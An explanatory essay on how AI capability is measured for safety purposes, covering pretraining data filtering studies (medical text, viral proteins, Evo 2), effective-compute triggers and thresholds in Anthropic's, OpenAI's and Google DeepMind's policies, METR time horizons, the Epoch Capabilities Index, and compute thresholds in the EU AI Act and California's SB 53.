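The simplest filter drops every page that a classifier judges to be medical. This loses a lot of harmless text, because only about half the tokens on the dropped pages were medical. It also misses a lot of medical text, because more than three quarters of all pages contained at least some medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered individual tokens, in two ways. Masking let the model read the medical tokens but didn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaced them with a placeholder, so the model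 never saw them.

Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers from unrelated fields. An untrained model has a high loss on everything, so a high medical loss proves little without the other two measurements. A filter has worked selectively if loss rises on medicine and stays about the same elsewhere. For a given medical loss, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering did.

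### From a loss gap to a compute slowdown

It is hard to judge whether a given gap in loss is large, so Rathi and Radford converted it into a compute slowdown, a relative of the effective compute that appears in some safety policies. The slowdown is the compute they spent on the filtered model, divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. Suppose the unfiltered models' medical loss follows a power law in compute:

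$$L(C) = k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

If a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ has *r* times the medical loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b} = r^{1/\alpha}$$

where $C_b$ is the compute at which an unfiltered model matches the filtered one. (The paper's appendix prints the fraction the other way up, which would make every slowdown less than 1.)

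For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The formula can turn a gap in loss into a much larger slowdown. If α were 0.1, a medical loss 1.4 times the unfiltered model's would give a slowdown of 29, and a loss 2.42 times the unfiltered model's would give about 6,900. The slowdown is also sensitive to α, the slope of the line. If α were 0.12, the same two gaps would give 17 and about 1,600.

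The 7,000-fold slowdown is also outside the range of compute that Rathi and Radford tested. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and the largest model used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown matches the 1.8-billion-parameter model with an unfiltered one of about 22 million parameters, roughly a third the size of the smallest model in the series. Rathi and Radford describe their method as interpolation, but to reach 7,000 they must have extrapolated the line to about an eighth of the smallest model's compute.

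The filtered model predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model with a thirtieth as many parameters, and this weaker claim doesn't depend on the extension. The figure for document filtering is also more reliable, because it corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, which is well inside the range.

Even when the slowdown is reliable, the two matched models may not be equally capable. A model with 22 million parameters is bad at English in general, while the filtered model is competent on most subjects other than medicine. Lourie and colleagues compared C4 and RedPajama and showed that models trained on different text can have equal loss but unequal scores.

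A slowdown is also a relative measure, but the danger depends on what the model can still do. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and a filter slows its progress on one subject 7,000-fold. Its loss on that subject would match that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1.4 × 10²² operations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models' MMLU scores began to rise above guessing near that amount of compute. So even after such a large slowdown, the model might still know something about the subject.

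The real slowdown at that scale might be much larger, because Rathi and Radford found that it grew with model size. But they warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from a handful of examples in its prompt.

Despite these problems, most of the study would have been impossible without loss, because the smaller models were too weak to answer medical questions even without a filter. Using loss, Rathi and Radford could compare many designs on models with up to 521 million parameters. They found, for instance, that waiting until 40% of the way through training to switch on the filter made it about ten times less effective. A developer who wants to test a filter for a truly dangerous ability before a large training run will also be unable to measure that ability with tasks, because the small models won't have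 it.

### What exams and free answers added

Rathi and Radford thought loss favoured their own method, so they didn't rely on it alone. Token filtering stops a model from learning to predict medical tokens, and medical loss measures how well the model predicts them. A high loss therefore confirms that the filter prevented that learning, but it is weaker evidence that the model can't perform medical tasks.

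The choice of test text makes this problem worse. Rathi and Radford stripped non-medical tokens from the medical papers before measuring loss, using the labelling method they had used to train the filter. If that method overlooks some kind of useful medical text, the filter will leave it in the training data and the loss test will leave it out.

They therefore trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, from India and the United States, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their scores in other subjects did not fall, except slightly in biology with token filtering. These results support the conclusion from loss, but a score near chance can't show how far below competence a model is. Both kinds of filter left the models near chance on the exams, even though the slowdowns the filters caused differed by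 a factor of more than 200.

Written answers showed the difference between the filters more clearly. Rathi and Radford asked the models common health questions from web searches and had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, grade the answers. The token-filtered models gave correct answers only a tenth to a twentieth as often as the unfiltered one (the paper's text and a figure caption give different ratios). Document filtering reduced correct answers by less. The grader counted an answer as correct if its statements were true, even if they didn't address the question, so these figures don't measure how often the models solved the questions.

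The answers also show what kind of knowledge was lost. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one token-filtered model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The document-filtered model correctly mentioned contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria. The near-chance exam scores gave little hint of this partial knowledge. For a dangerous subject, an evaluator would want to know about it, because a user might be able to fill in the rest.

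A model with a higher loss on a subject has not necessarily had more knowledge of it removed. Rathi and Radford also tested unlearning, which alters a finished model to make it worse at a subject. The unlearned model started with a loss on medical text three times as high as the token-removal model's. But when training on medical text resumed, its loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. Unlearning had probably disrupted the model's outputs more than it had erased the knowledge behind them.

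Refusals can also distort the results. After some training to decline medical questions, the token-removal model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did. Evaluators should therefore measure what a filter has removed by comparing versions that haven't been trained to refuse.

### When one virus family drives the average

Rathi and Radford could use task scores only at their largest model size. A study of protein models reports both loss and task scores at five sizes. These models treat a protein as a string of amino acids, drawn from 20 standard kinds, and learn by predicting hidden ones. Their loss covers only the hidden amino acids, and assigning equal probability to all 20 kinds would give a loss of about 3.0 nats.

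Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of the ESM-2 design with and without viral proteins in the training data. Besides loss, they tested how well the models predict the effects of mutations. The model ranks the mutations of a protein by how probable it finds them, and the researchers calculate the correlation between this ranking and one based on laboratory measurements. The table shows how removing all viral proteins changed the results on viral proteins:

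| Parameters | Increase in loss (nats) | Change in mutation-ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The increase in loss was statistically significant at every model size, but the fall in correlation was significant only for the two largest models. On non-viral proteins, loss changed by at most 0.008 nats.

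One reason for the difference is sample size. Maiwald and colleagues measured loss on 5,161 viral proteins but had only 31 sets of laboratory measurements for viral mutations. With that many proteins, even a loss increase of 0.006 nats was statistically significant, although it raises perplexity by only 0.6%. The mutation test was much less sensitive: at 150 million parameters, its result is compatible with a true fall in correlation of about 0.05. The lack of a significant change is therefore poor evidence that the filter did nothing.

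The small models also had less ability to lose. From the smallest size to the largest, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071, or 36% as much, for the filtered ones. Filtering mostly prevented an improvement that would have come with scale, and there was little improvement to prevent at 8 million parameters. The measured loss also depends on the task. At predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch, the filtered model was already 1.6 percentage points worse than the unfiltered one at 150 million parameters.

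The averages in the table hide large differences between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, made up only 18% of the test proteins. But at 3 billion parameters, they accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss, counting only families with at least 20 proteins in the test. If they account for the same share of the increase across the whole test set, loss rose by about 0.75 nats on retroviral proteins and about 0.05 on the rest, compared with the overall average of 0.173.

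The unfiltered model predicted retroviral proteins better than those of any other viral family, so filtering could reduce its performance more there. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering also tended to do more damage in other families where the unfiltered model predicted better.

That pattern complicates a safety claim, because the viruses a model predicts best may not be the most dangerous. At 650 million parameters, the average increase was 0.125 nats, but it was 0.361 for human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, 0.070 for listed pathogens other than influenza A, and 0.008 for influenza A. Reporting only the average would have exaggerated the effect on the viruses of most concern.

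Switching from loss to task scores doesn't solve this problem. At 3 billion parameters, the mutation-ranking correlation fell by an average of 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the influenza family. The average fall across all 31 datasets was 0.124, but it would have been about 0.07 without the six retroviral datasets. The correlation fell by 0.294 for the family that includes dengue, but Maiwald and colleagues had only three datasets for that family and couldn't be confident that the fall was real.

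The change for influenza may be small because the filtered model kept an ability it learned from other proteins, or because the unfiltered model never had much ability to lose. To tell which, an evaluator has to look at each model's scores as well as the change between them. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 models do worse on viral proteins than other protein models do, which makes the second explanation plausible for some families.

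They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance. They also caution that all their measures are proxies. Nobody has yet established how a change in loss or in mutation ranking translates into biological risk for models of this kind.

### Perplexity as safety evidence for Evo 2

Developers have already used loss to support a public claim about safety. Evo 2 is a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, released openly in February 2025. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. They reported the model's high perplexity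 on these genomes as evidence that the exclusion had worked.

DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. High perplexity on viral genomes is good evidence that the filter had its direct effect, which was to keep the model from learning to predict the kind of sequence its developers excluded. But this measure has the same weakness as medical loss in Rathi and Radford's study, because it tests what the filter acts on.

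Brixi and colleagues therefore added two other kinds of evidence. The probabilities that Evo 2 gave to mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in laboratory tests. When testers tried to make the model generate proteins from disease-causing human viruses, the results were effectively random. These tests are closer to what a malicious user would want, and their results are consistent with the perplexity result. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), an update on the model's publication in *Nature*, repeats this evidence but adds that future versions will need more safety work as they become more capable.

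All three tests examine the outputs of the model as released. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a broader framework that combines perplexity on viral genomes with tests of how well a model predicts the effects of mutations and how harmful a virus is. They applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and found that a model's internal representations can hold information that its output probabilities don't show. Both they and Maiwald and colleagues also found that further training can restore abilities targeted by data filtering.

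Anyone can download Evo 2's parameters, so an evaluation needs to consider what the model could do after someone modified it. Brixi and colleagues warned that later training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. For an open model, high perplexity at release is evidence that the developer applied the filter properly, but much weaker evidence that users can't restore the ability.

### Abilities that come from permitted data

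A model might also learn a dangerous ability from text that the filter correctly allowed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unanswered question, along with how much harmless data it would take and how the answer changes with scale. It also questions how well filtering can work when a harmful ability overlaps with a useful one, as with attacking and defending computer systems.

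Maiwald and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism. When they filtered out only some viral families, loss rose mainly on those families, so the models hadn't learned to predict the missing proteins from the remaining ones. But in the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of a mutated viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well it functions. This fits the idea that some of what a model learns from non-viral proteins carries over to viral ones, and that how much carries over depends on the task.

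Loss on the deleted text is a poor test for abilities that a model can derive from the remaining text. Suppose a filter removes every document that describes a dangerous procedure but leaves the textbooks that explain each principle behind it. The model may have a high loss on the deleted documents because it has never seen their terminology or layout, yet still be able to work out the procedure from the principles. An evaluator would discover this only by giving the model a task that requires the procedure, or a safe proxy for that task.

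## Which definitions do developers and regulators use?

Developers and regulators measure capability for three purposes: to decide when a model needs full safety testing, to decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and to track how fast AI is progressing. A measure that suits one purpose may not suit another. For example, loss takes so little compute to measure that developers can check it throughout a training run and use it to tell when a model needs testing, but they can't tell from loss whether the model would help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic's safety policy is the most useful case, because the company has published numbers for all three purposes and has since abandoned or rewritten several of them.

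### Effective compute as a trigger for testing

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in March of that year, required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. A model qualified if its effective compute on automated tests in risky domains had risen at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the base model was the same.

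Effective compute is the training compute that a baseline model would need to match a given model's performance. Suppose a developer uses a better training algorithm to train a new model with the same number of operations as the old one. If the old algorithm would have needed four times the compute to do as well, effective compute has risen fourfold, even though the number of operations has not changed.

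Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It used calendar time for improvements made after pretraining because it had no metric for them. By its rough estimates, the two rules would have triggered tests about equally often. It estimated that frontier training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms added a 2.8-fold gain, for a combined 11.8-fold. At that pace, effective compute rises fourfold in nearly seven months.

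Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter, allowing only three months between assessments and calling for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic later disclosed that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. To establish one, it would have had to forecast what a model with six times the effective compute could do on dangerous tasks, and forecasts of task success from compute have proved unreliable. In 2024 it dropped the buffer. It also extended the interval to six months, because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

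### Loss or task scores?

Anthropic called how to calculate effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Its definition refers to performance on "relevant task(s)", but its plan to track datasets during pretraining suggests a measure based on loss.

The calculation has the same structure either way. The developer trains baseline models with different amounts of compute, fits a curve to their results, and finds the point on the curve that matches the new model. If the curve is a power law in loss, the increase in effective compute is

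$$K = \left(\frac{L_{\text{old}}-L_\infty}{L_{\text{new}}-L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes and α is the slope of the curve. The compute slowdown in data-filtering studies comes from a similar conversion, and it is just as sensitive to α here. If the reducible loss falls by 10%, *K* is 2.9 when α is 0.1 and 8.2 when α is 0.05. The first figure wouldn't have triggered an assessment under Anthropic's rule, and the second would.

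With task scores, the developer fits a curve of pass rate against compute instead. If baseline models score 30% with 10²⁵ operations and 45% with four times as many, a new model that scores 45% has a *K* of 4 relative to the one that scored 30%. This works only where scores rise with compute, because when every baseline model scores zero, or nearly 100%, the same score fits a wide range of compute.

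The two methods can also give different results for the same model. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the success rate of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' Qwen model on MATH but barely changed its perplexity on the answers. Its effective compute would have risen sharply if calculated from task scores, but hardly at all if calculated from loss. Anthropic would have detected such a gain under its six-month rule, though perhaps months late.

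Averaging across datasets can also hide a large gain on the dataset that matters most for safety. Suppose a new model's effective compute rises 100-fold on that dataset and twofold on each of nine others. If the developer weights the datasets equally and averages on a logarithmic scale, the overall rise is about threefold, which is too small to trigger an assessment.

These faults are tolerable when effective compute only triggers testing. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary round of tests, and the six-month rule limits how long a missed alarm can delay them. But Anthropic also used effective compute to restrict training. If a model required stronger security than the company had in place, the company would not train another model with equal or greater effective compute until the security was ready. An error in the metric could then have halted a safe training run or let a dangerous one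 continue.

### Thresholds stated as real-world abilities

Most of Anthropic's capability thresholds in 2025 did not refer to loss or pass rates. A model would cross one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The baseline was what such people could achieve with 2023 online resources, given funding and up to a year. A model would cross another threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely.

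These definitions are closer to task-based than to loss-based ones, but they don't specify a set of problems or a success rate. Anthropic used task results as evidence when judging whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had to identify the likely ways of causing harm, test a version of the model without safety training, and try as hard to elicit the ability as a realistic attacker would. If it couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, so a weak test couldn't by itself clear a model.

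For automated research, Anthropic at first used an easier checkpoint. It assumed that a model was below the research thresholds if it couldn't perform a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models could do these tasks, Anthropic had to assess the thresholds directly. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

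In an outside review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR considered the survey weak because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

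### Fewer numerical triggers

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the fourfold rule. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current in early December. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly" in either case.

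OpenAI and Google DeepMind both initially tied evaluations to increases in effective compute, but their later frameworks rely on regular testing and on judgements about which models represent a substantial advance. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The range from twofold to sixfold suggests that nobody had a strong reason for choosing a particular number.

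The thresholds in those frameworks also describe real-world abilities. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if its effect, relative to a 2024 baseline, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework includes a level for models that can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at roughly comparable cost.

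Both companies mainly use tasks to judge whether a model has reached such levels. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, reports results on hacking competitions, known software vulnerabilities and simulated networks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High level for cybersecurity, but applied the safeguards for that level because it couldn't rule this out. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro describes tests on hacking challenges and on research-engineering problems that human experts had also attempted.

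### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic has one threshold that depends on the speed of progress across models. In version 2.1, a model would cross it by causing a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. Anthropic defined this as a one-year increase in the effective compute of the world's best model equal to two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It estimated the average year as

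$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35$$

The factors account for training compute, better algorithms and improvements after pretraining. Two years of 35-fold growth give a 1,225-fold increase, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The result depends heavily on the factor of 3, which was an informal estimate. A factor of 2 would give a threshold of about 550-fold, and a factor of 4 would give about 2,200-fold.

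Version 3.4 has no fixed multiple. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects twice the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities" that it would see without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Alternatively, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

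Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress starts with a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years of progress into one. Because the gains compound, the threshold is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold gain (9 × 2).

The same example shows why Anthropic distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. Suppose AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency improves ninefold in a year, while compute still grows threefold. The combined gain is 27-fold, which equals one and a half ordinary years of progress. To reach the 81-fold gain of two ordinary years without faster compute growth, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their usual rate.

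Under the July revision, Anthropic also would not count the threshold as met if AI merely offset a slowdown, such as when progress would have halved without AI tools but stays constant with them. The tools would have doubled progress in one sense, but Anthropic wants to detect the start of a process in which AI keeps accelerating its own improvement. It admits that this has been difficult to turn into a measurable definition.

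### METR's time horizon

A developer needs a scale to measure progress before it can say that progress has doubled. Aggregate loss would be a poor choice because it doesn't reflect most of what reinforcement learning and tools add. The two best-known alternatives are based on task results.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses ability as the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it paid skilled people to do the task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each model six times per task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

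$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the decline, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, but reach 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less. A model with a long 50% horizon may therefore still be too unreliable for a procedure with many steps.

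The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish much faster. A model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

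The estimates became less precise as models improved, so an exact horizon in hours means little for the strongest models. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that, by November, abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure.

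The essay *How to game the METR plot* gives two reasons why METR's time horizons are fragile. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models it discusses, so success on one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Companies also train their models on similar hacking and machine-learning problems, so the horizon may grow faster than ability at other work. METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence about a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

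When the horizon is used to measure pace, the result also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's 2026 update, reports that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings a year and threefold is 1.6, so by this measure the pace had already doubled from its pre-2024 level. But the essay attributes the faster growth to developers spending more of their compute on reinforcement learning, and predicts that it will slow once that share is large. Anthropic's conditions about automation and further acceleration are meant to exclude temporary boosts like this.

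### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Its index uses the same formula from educational testing that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capability, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single test items. Epoch estimates each model's ability together with each benchmark's difficulty and how steeply its scores rise with ability. This can place two models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks.

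Unlike a time horizon, the index has no natural unit. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, which means only that it was somewhat ahead of GPT-5 across the available benchmarks. The score doesn't show which tasks a model can do, so it would make a poor capability threshold for weapons or cyberattacks. The index also averages over many skills, so a large change in one dangerous skill might barely change the score.

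The index covers a wider range of ability than any single benchmark because Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones. If a benchmark's steepness is 0.2, a model 20 points above its difficulty scores 98.2%, and gaining five more points raises the score only to 99.3%. On a benchmark with the same steepness whose difficulty equals the model's capability, the same gain raises the score from 50% to 73%. Without new, harder benchmarks, the index would lose precision for the most capable models, as METR's task suite did.

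Doubled progress on this scale means gaining twice as many points in a year. This matches Anthropic's example of 9-fold growth becoming 81-fold only if every point corresponds to the same multiple of effective compute. Version 3.4 doesn't specify which index measures aggregate capabilities, so two careful analysts could reach different answers about the same models.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

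Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was a practical test of this kind of threshold. In it, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based evaluations had saturated.

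METR, which had access to an unredacted version, disagreed in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The figure of 1.97 is below 2, but no available measure is precise enough to distinguish the two.

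A broader investigation by METR gave a similar estimate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The estimate for Anthropic relied on the Epoch index. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same investigation that the threshold had already been crossed. The data can't settle whether it has, because the interval extends well to both sides of 2.

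A threshold based on a company's internal rate of progress is hard for outsiders to check, whereas anyone with access to a released model can rerun a task test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

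On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the filing's explanation that Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model didn't appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing describes a trend.

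Expectations are worth counting because benchmark results show the pace of research only after the research has produced a model, so a company that waits for a clear trend will respond late. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. However, a forecast is even harder to verify than a measurement, and Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

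Anthropic has also begun to treat the pace of AI development as a policy question separate from the safety of individual models. It plans to produce a policy framework on pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up.

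### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have to decide which companies a law covers before anyone has tested their models. The European Union's AI Act does this by presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will.

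Training compute measures how much computation went into training a model, whereas loss and task success measure how well the model performs. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on prompts, refusals or the choice of test. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit.

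The link between compute and ability weakens over time. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated, then after three years a developer can match a 10²⁵-operation model with about 1/22 of the compute, well below the threshold. The presumption also covers models that are no longer at the frontier. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, used almost four times the threshold, but today's systems have long surpassed that model. The count also excludes the computation used to run a model, which MIRI's estimates suggest can partly substitute for training.

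The Act therefore sets criteria based on ability alongside the compute threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and allows regulators to assess them with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk after considering its benchmark performance, autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools, as well as its size, training data and number of users. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose such a risk, but its developer can argue that, exceptionally, it doesn't.

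California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but they can choose which measures to use. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, voluntary company policies served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.
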